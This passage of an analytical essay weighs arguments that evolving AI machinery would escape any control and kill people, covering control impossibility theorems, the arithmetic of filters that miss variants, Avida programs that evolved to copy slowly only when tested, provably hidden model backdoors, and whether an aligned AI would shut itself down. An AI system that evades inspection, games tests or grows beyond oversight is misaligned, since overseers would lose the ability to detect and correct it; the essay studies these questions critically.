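Besides relying on Rice's theorem, Landry said that to control a system, one must know its inputs, model what happens inside it, predict its outputs, compare them with a standard of safety and prevent the unsafe ones. He thinks each step faces an insurmountable barrier, and that failure at any one of them would defeat the whole effort. But the barriers, as he describes them, only prevent anyone from doing the steps completely and in every case. Patients often recover even though their doctors cannot do any of these steps completely.

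Other impossibility results have the same limitation:

- *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the physicist David Wolpert's proof that no device can control itself, and that there can be no infallible, general-purpose control apparatus. "Infallible" and "general-purpose" are demanding words, and a thermostat is neither. The paper allows that a conclusive proof about AI may be out of reach, in which case a softer argument would be that control is difficult.
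- Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. Control could fall short of this and still keep people alive.
- *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the system it explains must differ from that system for at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of simplicity as the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. It gives no reason to think that the difference will be dangerous.

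Ellen recognises the difference between complete and sufficient control, since he claims that the control needed exceeds the control possible. Proving this would require quantifying both, or at least showing that the control needed is always greater, but the theorems above concern only the control possible.

Landry, Ellen and Sandberg have been trying to formalise the argument. Their call for collaborators, *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, states that "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation" that proves the claim from realistic premises. According to the call, Landry has formalised his reasoning, but in a mixture of computer programs and analytical language that other researchers cannot readily check. Ellen has also said that he does not claim to have a mathematical proof.

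"Hashiness" is how thoroughly a function mixes up its input. A cryptographic hash function is an extreme case, because changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, and nobody can predict which ones without running the function. Sandberg's proposed model uses one simple function to represent the AI and another to represent the system that is supposed to keep it aligned. The aim is to find how complex and how hashy the AI function can be before the control function can no longer keep the AI function's output within a desired range.

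This is a sensible way to make the question precise, and the answer will probably depend on how hashy real machinery is. *The Limits of AI Explainability* includes a result that, for functions chosen at random, any explanation much shorter than the function does about as well as guessing. If machinery's effects on the world were like that, premise 5 would be very plausible. But pumps and fans are far more regular than random functions, which is why engineers can design them with short equations. To apply a theorem about hashy functions to an automated economy, someone would also have to show by measurement that the economy was hashy in the relevant ways.

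The project planned to draft at least one paper by the following April. HorizonOmega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, which announced a June 2025 meeting, lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. The paper does not seem to have appeared since, though a preprint could easily have escaped notice. The meeting's programme included a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" In July 2025, *Limits to Control*, Ellen's description of the field, still listed impossibility theorems among the things researchers aim to discover and verify.

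The planned paper would also have proved only one of the two claims Landry and Ellen need, that no control system could contain an AGI's effects. The call for collaborators left the other claim, that those effects converge on conditions that kill people, for later work.

### Filters and what they miss

Another of Ellen's arguments does not rely on an impossibility theorem. Like Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, he expects attempts at control to select for whatever evades them, so a filter that removes harmful variants would leave the ones it cannot detect to multiply. He adds that any method for improving the filter will also miss something, and so has the same problem.

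Whether a harmful variant spreads depends on how fast it multiplies and how often something catches it. Suppose its numbers would grow by a factor g each cycle if nobody intervened, and that the filter catches and removes each copy with probability d per cycle. The variant spreads only if

g(1 − d) > 1

If g is 1.1, the filter has to catch more than 9.1 percent of the copies each cycle for the variant to die out. For the cooling module, whose ratio to the old one grows by a factor of 1.056 a month, catching about 5.3 percent a month would be enough. Even a variant that doubled every cycle would die out if the filter caught more than half of the copies. A filter can therefore be incomplete, even quite poor, and still be sufficient.

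The danger comes from variants with d close to zero. Suppose 1,000 machines run harmful code with a g of 1.1. On 999 of them, the code is a conspicuous type that the filter catches 20 percent of the time. On the last one, it is a hidden type that the filter catches 1 percent of the time. Each cycle, the number of machines with the conspicuous type is multiplied by 0.88 on average, and the number with the hidden type by 1.089. After 30 cycles, an average of about 22 machines have the conspicuous type and 13 have the hidden type. After 60 cycles, the averages are fewer than one and about 167.

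So Ellen is right that the filter changes the mix. The hidden type has gone from 0.1 percent of the harmful code to nearly all of it. But without the filter, about 304,000 machines would be running harmful code after 60 cycles, including 304 with the hidden type. The filter has slowed both types and has not increased the number of machines running the hidden type.

Removing the conspicuous type could help the hidden type spread if the two were competing for the same machines. In a full data centre, the removal frees machines that the hidden type can take over. Antibiotics sometimes have this effect when they kill the susceptible bacteria that were keeping a resistant strain in check. The operator can avoid it by filling the empty machines with clean software before anything else spreads to them.

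Selection for evasion also requires a blind spot that stays in the same place, because the hidden type has to pass on whatever makes it hard to catch. If the operator thoroughly inspects a random 10 percent of machines each cycle, some harmful copies will escape for a long time, but only by luck, and their copies will be as easy to catch as any others. If inspections never cover the code that controls fans, everything harmful that survives will be in that code, and so will its copies.

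Selection can persistently get around attempts to control it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tested programs in Avida for fast copying, and programs evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test. He then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. Programs soon evolved that copied themselves quickly only some of the time, so a fair number passed the test by chance and sped up afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the increase in copying speed by measuring it in the main environment and removing any programs that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

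The second trick worked because each mutant took the test only once. A program that copies itself quickly half the time has an even chance of passing one test, but only about one chance in a million of passing all twenty if it is tested twenty times. Ofria's final method was better still because it measured behaviour where it mattered, so programs could no longer behave one way in the test and another way outside it. But he knew that he was looking for fast copying and could measure it exactly, an advantage that the operator of an automated economy would lack.

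His success also counts against Ellen's claim that improving a filter only moves the problem elsewhere. Every filter misses something, but a variant has to get past all of them. Three filters that each miss 10 percent of harmful variants would together miss 0.1 percent, provided that their misses were independent. Hiding may also slow a variant's growth. If a variant with a g of 1.1 can hide only by doing something that reduces its growth by 10 percent, its growth factor falls to 0.99, and it dies out even if no filter catches it.

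Some harmful code is almost impossible to find. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it, an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. For certain simple kinds of model, even an inspector with full access to the weights could not feasibly detect it. Ellen rightly cites this kind of result as evidence that inspection has limits. But a cryptographer designed this backdoor, and blind selection is unlikely to produce anything similar. Selection is much more likely to exploit gaps in inspection that the inspector has overlooked.

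### The speed of selection

Even a variant that nothing can detect needs time to spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) that natural selection is extremely slow compared with design. Selection cannot look ahead, so each change has to be useful by itself when it appears, whereas an engineer can change many parts at once and test the result the same day. Most useful changes disappear by chance while they are still rare. A trait with an advantage of s per generation has about a 2s chance of surviving this stage, and those that survive take many generations to spread.

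For a trait that does spread, Yudkowsky used an approximation for the number of generations it takes to go from one member of a population of size N to all of them:

2 ln(N)/s

The ratio of members with the trait to members without it starts at about 1 to N and is about N to 1 near the end, so it grows by a factor of N². Since it grows by a factor of about eˢ each generation, this takes ln(N²)/s = 2 ln(N)/s generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000.

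Among a million components, a trait with a 1 percent advantage would take about 2,760 generations. That is 230 years if the components are replaced once a month, and less than 8 years if they are replaced once a day. The size of the population makes little difference, since a billion components would take only one and a half times as long. The advantage and the length of a generation matter much more:

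| Advantage per generation | Generations | At one a month | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27,600 | 2,300 years | 76 years |
| 1% | 2,760 | 230 years | Under 8 years |
| 10% | 276 | 23 years | 9 months |

Selection is therefore slow for animals but need not be for software. Ellen makes this point against Yudkowsky, who he thinks neglects how quickly code can spread between standardised machines. He also objects to treating a trait's advantage as fixed. For example, a drought that comes once in 200 years might kill all but a few members of a population, and the survivors might be ones that had seemed relatively unfit. One drought could then cause a change that would take thousands of generations under the formula. This is a fair criticism of the formula, though such an event is as likely to favour a harmless trait as a harmful one.

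Landry estimates that selection among the components of self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the Earth's ecosystems. Ellen gives four reasons for expecting something this fast, when biological evolution took 3.7 billion years to produce a species capable of causing a mass extinction:

- Selection could co-opt functions that the machinery already has.
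- Standardised hardware lets code spread without much physical matter having to move.
- Machines can make hardware components in days to months, while people take decades to grow up.
- The present state of the Earth is much further from what machinery needs than from what people need, so the machinery would have more reason to change it.

The first two are good reasons to expect selection to act much faster on code than on animals. The third confuses the time needed to make a component with the time until something replaces it. A factory may take three months to make a chip that then runs for five years. At five years per generation, 500 years is only 100 generations, and a trait would need an advantage of about 28 percent per generation to spread through a million chips in that time. The fourth concerns how much damage the machinery would do, and affects the timing only indirectly. A wide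 gap might give a large advantage to components that began to close it, but it would also take longer to close.

None of the four reasons gives a rate, and Ellen does not report a calculation behind Landry's figure of 500 years. A rough calculation shows how much the figure depends on the assumptions. At one generation a month, 500 years contain 6,000 generations, enough for two traits with a 1 percent advantage to spread one after the other. At one generation a day, there is time for 66. Several traits can also spread at once, particularly in software, where a programmer can combine modules from different sources. Nobody knows how many such changes would turn machinery that people can live alongside into machinery that kills them, so the 500-year figure is best treated as Landry's judgement and could be far too high or far too low.

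Cycles may also be a better basis for comparison than years. If a harmful variant has a g of 1.1, a filter has to catch 9.1 percent of its copies per cycle, whether a cycle lasts a month or a day. Human inspectors could not keep up if copying became thirty times as fast, but automated ones might, because the hardware that speeds up copying can speed up inspection as well. The engineers or AI systems that redesign components can also counter selection through the redesign term of the Price equation each time they issue a new version, but only for changes they have noticed.

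Ellen responds to the claim that design is faster by arguing that selection is more comprehensive. Engineers designed the camera much faster than evolution produced the eye, and a camera avoids the eye's awkward arrangement, in which nerves sit in front of the light sensors. But a camera does not heal or clean itself. Selection acts on everything about an organism that affects its survival, whether or not anyone has thought of it, while a designer works only on the effects that appear in the design.

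That is true, and it explains why selection could find gaps that a designer had left. But the eye's fine details accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, in an immense number of animals. Selection over only a few thousand generations would be much less thorough. Ellen's argument requires selection to be both comprehensive and quick, and the example of the eye supports only the claim that it is comprehensive.

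### An aligned system that foresees the problem

If Landry and Ellen are right that selection would eventually defeat any attempt at control, a superintelligent AI that cared about people could presumably work this out, since they have. One reader of Petillo's summary compared such an AI to a villager who loves his neighbours and has been bitten by a werewolf. The villager learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill everyone, and that nobody will be able to stop him. The reader said that he would kill himself first, and that a more capable man would also make sure no werewolf could bite anyone in the village again.

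Commenters on Ellen's post made similar suggestions. An aligned AI with no rivals might spend much less than 500 years putting the world in better order and warning people about the danger of building AI, then shut itself down. It might rebuild itself from biological materials, so that its needs were closer to ours, or keep most of its machinery away from Earth. One commenter pointed out that only one of these possibilities has to work.

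The defenders replied that the story of the villager assumes its own conclusion. Saying that he "routinely works to protect" the village implies that he can control what happens to it, and according to the convergence argument, nothing can do this for long. They added that the AI might decide lasting alignment between machines and people was impossible, stop caring about it, and pursue another goal. Ellen made much the same reply to the commenters on his post. He also objected that an AI rebuilt from living tissue would no longer be artificial, or as capable as they imagined.

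The charge of assuming the conclusion seems mistaken, because the reader grants that alignment will not last and asks only what an AI would do while it was still aligned. The question is a fair response to Petillo's summary, according to which even an AI that begins with good goals would end up destroying biological life. People do not normally abandon a goal when they learn that it is out of reach in the long run. A doctor who knows that all her patients will eventually die still treats them. An AI that could not keep people safe for ever could still value the centuries in which it could, and want to stop before it became dangerous.

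Stopping is also much easier than the control that premise 5 rules out, because the AI has to switch off its machinery only once, while it still can, rather than correct every harmful variant for thousands of years. If Landry's estimate is about right, it might have a century or more to act. It would not have to trust its later judgement either, because it could fix a date at the start and build its hardware so that essential parts could not be replaced after that date. By the defenders' reasoning, selection would favour any components that got round the deadline, so the date would have to come within a few generations of components.

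The defenders have a better answer, which concerns what happens after the AI shuts down. If it shuts down completely, it cannot prevent anyone from building another, and the next one may not be aligned. If it leaves machines behind to enforce a ban, those machines have to maintain themselves for as long as the ban lasts, and are exposed to the same selection. People would therefore have to enforce the ban, but by then they might have relied on the AI for food, power and medicine for several generations. They would need enough working knowledge to run those systems without it, so the AI would have to start teaching them well before the shutdown date it had set.

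The objection also helps only if someone first builds an AI that cares about people and understands the danger, which nobody yet knows how to do. Petillo says he assumed initial alignment because an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone even without substrate-needs convergence. Ellen thinks it is reckless to stake all life on Earth on the hope that competing companies will produce an AI willing to switch itself off. Even if he is right, that does not prove premise 5.

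## Whether what machines need would conflict with what people need

An AI that cared about people would have reason to switch off its machinery only if the machinery would otherwise become deadly. According to Premise 6, it would, because selection favours conditions that people cannot survive. For that to happen, machinery must not only last but also spread or change its surroundings, and the result must be lethal.

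### Lasting, spreading and changing the surroundings

Landry's two fixed points are continuing to exist and increasing the capacity to do so. Ellen thinks they reinforce each other, because machinery that can repair its parts can soon make more of them, and having more parts gives it more capacity for repair. But they can also conflict. Suppose there are two types of automated factory. Each year, 2 percent of the durable type close and every 100 try to build 10 more, while 20 percent of the fast type close and every 100 try to build 60 more. While vacant sites are plentiful, every attempt succeeds, so the durable type grows by 8 percent a year and the fast type by 40 percent.

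Once factories occupy every site, a new one can open only when an old one closes. In a region full of fast factories, 20 sites in every 100 come free each year and 60 new factories compete for them, so a third of attempts succeed. A few durable factories in that region would gain 3.3 percent a year and lose 2 percent, and would slowly take over. In a region full of durable factories, only a fifth of attempts succeed. The fast type would gain 12 percent a year there, lose 20 percent, and die out.

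Selection therefore favours spreading when there is room to expand and lasting when there isn't. Ellen's argument depends on there being room, and there would be a lot of it, because farms and forests would be available for machinery unless something prevented building there.

Selection favours factories that change their surroundings only if they keep enough of the benefit themselves. Suppose a few durable factories in the full region start clearing farmland. The work wears out their machines, so 3 percent of these factories close each year instead of 2 percent, and every 100 of them clear two new sites a year. If they build on those sites themselves, their numbers grow by about 1 percent a year. If any factory can build there, nearly all the sites go to others, and the factories that clear land decline by about 1 percent a year. A factory that clears land can usually occupy it, whereas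 drier air over a continent would help every rival equally, so selection should favour taking land much more strongly than altering the atmosphere.

### What convergence requires

Machinery can change without converging. Convergence means that populations that start out different end up with the same traits. Squid and vertebrates, for example, independently evolved eyes with a lens, but the nerves are behind the light sensors in squid and in front of them in vertebrates. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have not removed that difference, probably because eyes with an intermediate arrangement would see worse.

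Machinery could get stuck in the same way. Suppose circuits last for different lengths of time depending on whether they have a protective coating, which also traps heat, and on the gas around them:

| | Ordinary air | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Coated circuits | 10 years | 9 years |
| Bare circuits | 3 years | 12 years |

A population of coated circuits in ordinary air will tend to stay as it is, because removing only the coating or changing only the gas would shorten the circuits' lives. A population of bare circuits in nitrogen will also tend to stay as it is. An engineer could make both changes at once, but that would be planning rather than selection. Selection favours durability in both environments, but people can breathe only in the air.

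The claim that machinery converges on whatever its parts need also leaves open what those needs will be. Selection can adapt parts to their surroundings as well as favor parts that change their surroundings. If salty air corrodes chips near the sea, sealing a chip protects it immediately, whereas drying out the coast would take enormous effort and help every other machine there. Ellen cites the large gap between present conditions on Earth and those machinery needs as a reason to expect rapid change. But a larger gap gives a greater advantage to parts that can work without those conditions.

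Ellen could reply that the machinery does not have to end up in any particular state. People need many conditions to stay within narrow limits, so almost any other state would kill them. If ten conditions each had an even chance of staying tolerable, all ten would do so only about one time in 1,000. The worry is reasonable, but the calculation assumes the conditions are set at random. They would start from the Earth's present values, which suit existing hardware quite well.

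### The conditions hardware needs

Ellen first argues from chemistry that machines and people need incompatible conditions. A living body depends on constant reactions between soft molecules in water, and these work only near room temperature. Hardware is made of hard materials that barely react at that temperature, so manufacturers can make standard parts that behave the same way everywhere. Reshaping these materials takes temperatures like those of molten rock. Ellen concludes that hardware needs extreme temperatures, little oxygen or water, and toxic chemicals.

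The needs of hardware in use mostly don't conflict with those of people. ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose guidelines most data centres follow, recommends cooling air between 18 and 27 °C, which would also suit an office. Ordinary commercial chips work in surroundings from 0 to 70 °C, and many chips for cars work from −40 to 125 °C. Cold air saves on cooling, but none of these chips needs the extreme temperatures it can tolerate.

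Chip factories are much less tolerant, but they need conditions close to those people need. The area where machines print patterns on the chips typically stays within a fraction of a degree of about 21 °C, at around 45 percent humidity, because even slight expansion would misalign the layers. The air is breathable and extremely clean, and technicians wear full suits mainly to protect the chips from flakes of skin. Factories rinse the chips in water so pure that engineers measure its contaminants in parts per trillion, and they make it from ordinary fresh water. Chips would be harder to make on a hot, dusty planet with salty water.

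The conditions that would kill people are inside the equipment. Some steps use arsine, a highly poisonous gas, and silicon melts at 1,414 °C. The factory needs that heat only in the crucible, and heating the rest of the building would ruin the factory. Enclosing a process also takes far fewer resources than changing its surroundings. A million factories, each containing a million cubic metres of air, would hold about one four-millionth of the Earth's atmosphere. If they all needed pure nitrogen, they could fill their buildings with it and leave the rest of the atmosphere alone.

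Ellen calls temperature and pressure misleading examples, because a controller can measure and adjust them. He expects the real conflict to involve countless subtler conditions that nobody is tracking. Such conditions may exist, but he does not name any, so this part of the argument is hard to test.

He could make a better argument that machinery could ruin conditions for people without needing the new conditions, as long as it tolerated them better than people do. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began releasing oxygen as waste. They did not need an atmosphere full of it, but it was poisonous to much of the life that existed then. Organisms that oxygen kills survive today in places such as mud and animals' guts.

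Waste heat could cause a similar conflict. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If machinery used 1,200 terawatts from nuclear reactors, the extra heat would be 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the planet by roughly 2 °C. Energy use growing at 3 percent a year would reach that level in about 140 years. Another 78 years of growth would raise the extra heat to 10 percent of absorbed sunlight and the warming to, very roughly, 20 °C. People could no longer live outdoors in most places, but many chips would still work. The machinery would also be harder to cool, but a factory that cut its own energy use would bear the whole loss and get almost none of the benefit. Solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

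### Competition for energy, land and materials

The growth that makes waste heat dangerous can also harm people by using up what they live on. Species compete hardest when they need the same things, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry rely on this kind of conflict. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they point out that people and AI already share energy, computing power and data, and warn that AI able to copy itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. Energy is the most serious of these, since people can live without computing power.

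*The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes data centres as competing with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and people for water and energy. It notes that people build them willingly, so they must offer something in return. Today's competition is therefore mostly over which human uses get the electricity. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) states that nobody can say whether evolving AI would occupy the same niche as people, but that competition for chips and energy has "arguably" begun.

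The usual ecological argument for expecting a single winner is competitive exclusion. Bardi illustrates it in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, using a 1934 experiment. The biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi imagines AI covering the land with solar panels until people are "paneled out".

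The incentive to use farmland to power AI could be strong. There are about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, most of it pasture. A solar farm of that size would average around 60 kilowatts, enough to run several dozen of today's most powerful AI chips. If those chips earned more than a person could pay for food, the land would go to the solar farm in an open market, even if the air and temperature stayed the same.

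Bardi doubts that things would go that far. He expects a boundary between people and AI like the treeline, above which grass survives because trees cannot live there. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and he estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people, though he gives no source for this. The comparison also overstates the separation, because trees cannot grow above the treeline at all, whereas a panel in Germany still produces roughly half as much as one in the Sahara. Once the deserts were full, it could still be worth installing panels on farmland.

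Competition between AI systems could make this worse. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* describes two hypothetical AI-run states in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One tries to satisfy its people's every desire. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, becomes more powerful, and might eventually take over the first.

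The second state's lead depends on whether spending on people grows with the economy. Suppose a state grows by 5 percent a year if it reinvests everything. If the first state always spends a fifth of its output on its people, it grows by 4 percent. The second, if it spends nothing on them, is then 2.6 times as large after a century and about 120 times as large after five centuries. But if the first state's spending starts at a fifth of its output and stays fixed, it soon becomes a trivial share, and the second state's lead never exceeds 25 percent. Keeping a stable population alive is therefore much cheaper in the long run than the scenario suggests. A 25 percent lead might still decide a war, though, and land does not grow with the economy. If the states ran out of land, the fields that feed people would still take up space the first state could otherwise use to grow.

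Ellen expects people to have nothing to trade for those fields, because engines already do most heavy work, AI would do the thinking, and human bodies cannot make chips. He concludes that the machinery would stop exchanging anything with people. But someone who owns land or shares can live without working. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about an economy of computer-simulated human minds, thinks people who had invested in it would become rich. Landry thinks such an economy would stop dealing with them. Hanson's outcome requires something to keep enforcing human property rights after people can no longer do so.

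### Other planets and other substrates

Commenters on Ellen's post suggested that machinery could avoid competing with people for land by going to other planets. Bardi thinks it would go to space anyway, because a solar panel there receives 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre continuously, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that used the rest could leave the Earth to people and give up very little energy.

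Ellen replies that expecting machines to leave Earth is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population cannot decide this unless something coordinates it, and the machines that stayed would save the resources needed to leave. He is right that spreading to a new place does not empty the old one. Fish still live in the sea, although some of their descendants moved onto land. Cheap energy in space would reduce the incentive to take more of the Earth, but it would not remove the machinery already here.

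Bardi expects AI to keep some equatorial land and mine whatever minerals remain, perhaps leaving people with too few to maintain their present technology.

Building the machinery in space from the start would avoid having to move it off Earth later. People or an aligned AI would then have to keep it from coming back, which falls under premise 5. Watching a gap millions of kilometres wide seems easier than watching an entire economy on the same planet.

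Another suggestion is to change what the machinery is made of. Petillo asked Ellen whether the argument would apply to creatures that companies had bioengineered to do the work of advanced AI. Ellen answered that it would apply only to a limited extent, if at all, unless the creatures transferred their minds to machines. Landry's general theory behind this is that the more two kinds of agent share a metabolism, meaning the way they obtain and use energy and materials, the more they will tend to become aligned rather than diverge.

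The ecological evidence does not fit this theory well. Locusts share nearly all of our metabolism and destroy our crops. Microbes around hot vents on the ocean floor live in conditions that would kill us, and they do us no harm. Neanderthals had almost the same needs as modern humans, and Bardi cites their disappearance as an example of competitive exclusion. Different needs can keep species apart. Machinery with a human metabolism would be less likely to poison people, but it would compete with them for food.

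People and AI might also merge. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a speculative idea from Rainey and Michael Hochberg. People would supply energy and reproduction, AI would handle information, and the two would become so interdependent that they evolved as a single individual. Ellen expects that selection would remove the human parts because they would work less well than the machine parts. A reader replied that AI might value human-like experience and find it easier to get from living tissue, and that computers already combine different kinds of processor instead of using only one.

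If people merged with machines, they might not keep much of what they have now. Mitochondria, which release energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria. They have survived for well over a billion years, but human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own.

### Virulence

Killing people might also be bad for the machinery. Boudry points out that viruses often become less lethal. The usual explanation is that a virus needs its host to live long enough to infect another. Suppose a mild strain infects 0.1 new hosts a day for 20 days, a moderate strain 0.4 a day for ten days, and a deadly strain 0.6 a day for three days before the host dies. They cause 2, 4 and 1.8 new infections, so the moderate strain spreads best.

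This limits harm, but the harm can still be severe. In 1950, Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Less lethal strains soon became common, but many still killed 70 to 95 percent of infected rabbits.

The limit also depends on the pathogen needing its host. A fungus that attacks frogs can persist in species that tolerate it, so it loses little when it kills off a rarer one. A 2019 study by Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the fungus to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species, though other researchers have questioned the evidence for many of them. The virus that causes Covid evolved in other animals before it reached people, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, so its effects on people had not shaped it. Self-sufficient machinery would not need people, so it would lose little if they died out.

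### Restraint

Selection between groups can sometimes favour restraint that selection within each group opposes. Suppose two regions have 100 factories each, and 80 factories in the first region and 20 in the second limit how much they take from their region's shared water supply. After ten years, the first region has grown to 150 factories, while the second still has 100 because its water is running short. Within each region, the unrestrained factories have multiplied 20 percent more than the restrained ones, so the restrained share has fallen from 80 to 77 percent in the first region and from 20 to 17 percent in the second. But across both regions combined, it has risen from 50 to 53 percent.

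For this to continue, new regions have to copy the successful ones before careless factories take those over from within. That is possible, but it would protect water because factories need water, and it would protect people only if regions that harmed people did worse as a result. People could make that happen by retaliating, though Ellen expects a war over the infrastructure to hurt people more than it hurts the machinery.

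*Serious Games* (2026) suggests studying competition between people and AI as a war of attrition, a model in which two sides take growing losses until one gives up the resource. How long each side holds out depends on how much the resource is worth to it and how much it can bear to lose. Repeated contests might lead to conventions or agreements. The model offers some hope that people could keep resources that are worth more to them than to the machinery. For example, people would hold out longest for farmland, and the machinery might use desert instead. But selection could favour systems that never give up, if they lost little by holding out.

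Restraint could also come from culture or design. One commenter asked Ellen why there are still cows in India, where the Hindu majority could eat them but has long refused to. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that cows and people need nearly the same environment, and that a person who eats meat stops growing at adult size, while machinery that fed on human resources could keep expanding. Four thousand years is only about 160 human generations, and software could pass through that many in months, so the first reply can fit Landry's estimate of under 500 years for extinction. The commenter's example shows that a more powerful species can restrain itself, but Ellen gives good reasons to doubt that such restraint would last as long in machinery.

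Ellen finally answers that restraint would have to be almost universal, because a small group that ignored it could kill everyone. *Why AI risk might not be about superintelligence* similarly argues that a single destructive variant would not have to survive for long or become dominant if it acted faster than people could respond. This is convincing for harms that one system could cause alone, such as releasing an engineered disease. If each of a million independent systems had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it is 63 percent. But a variant that kills everyone and then disappears does not spread by meeting its own needs, so this danger would exist even if substrate-needs convergence were false.

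The harms that the hypothesis predicts would occur only at a large scale. Suppose one rogue factory complex covers a square kilometre and doubles in area every year. It would take about 27 years to cover all the land on Earth, and would still cover less than 1 percent after 20 years. Other systems would have plenty of time to notice it, and a reason to stop it, because it would be taking their sites too. Restrained systems would then need only to be common enough to win, which is a much weaker requirement than Ellen's. But they would also have to keep putting resources into enforcement, and a system that left this to its neighbours could use those resources to grow.
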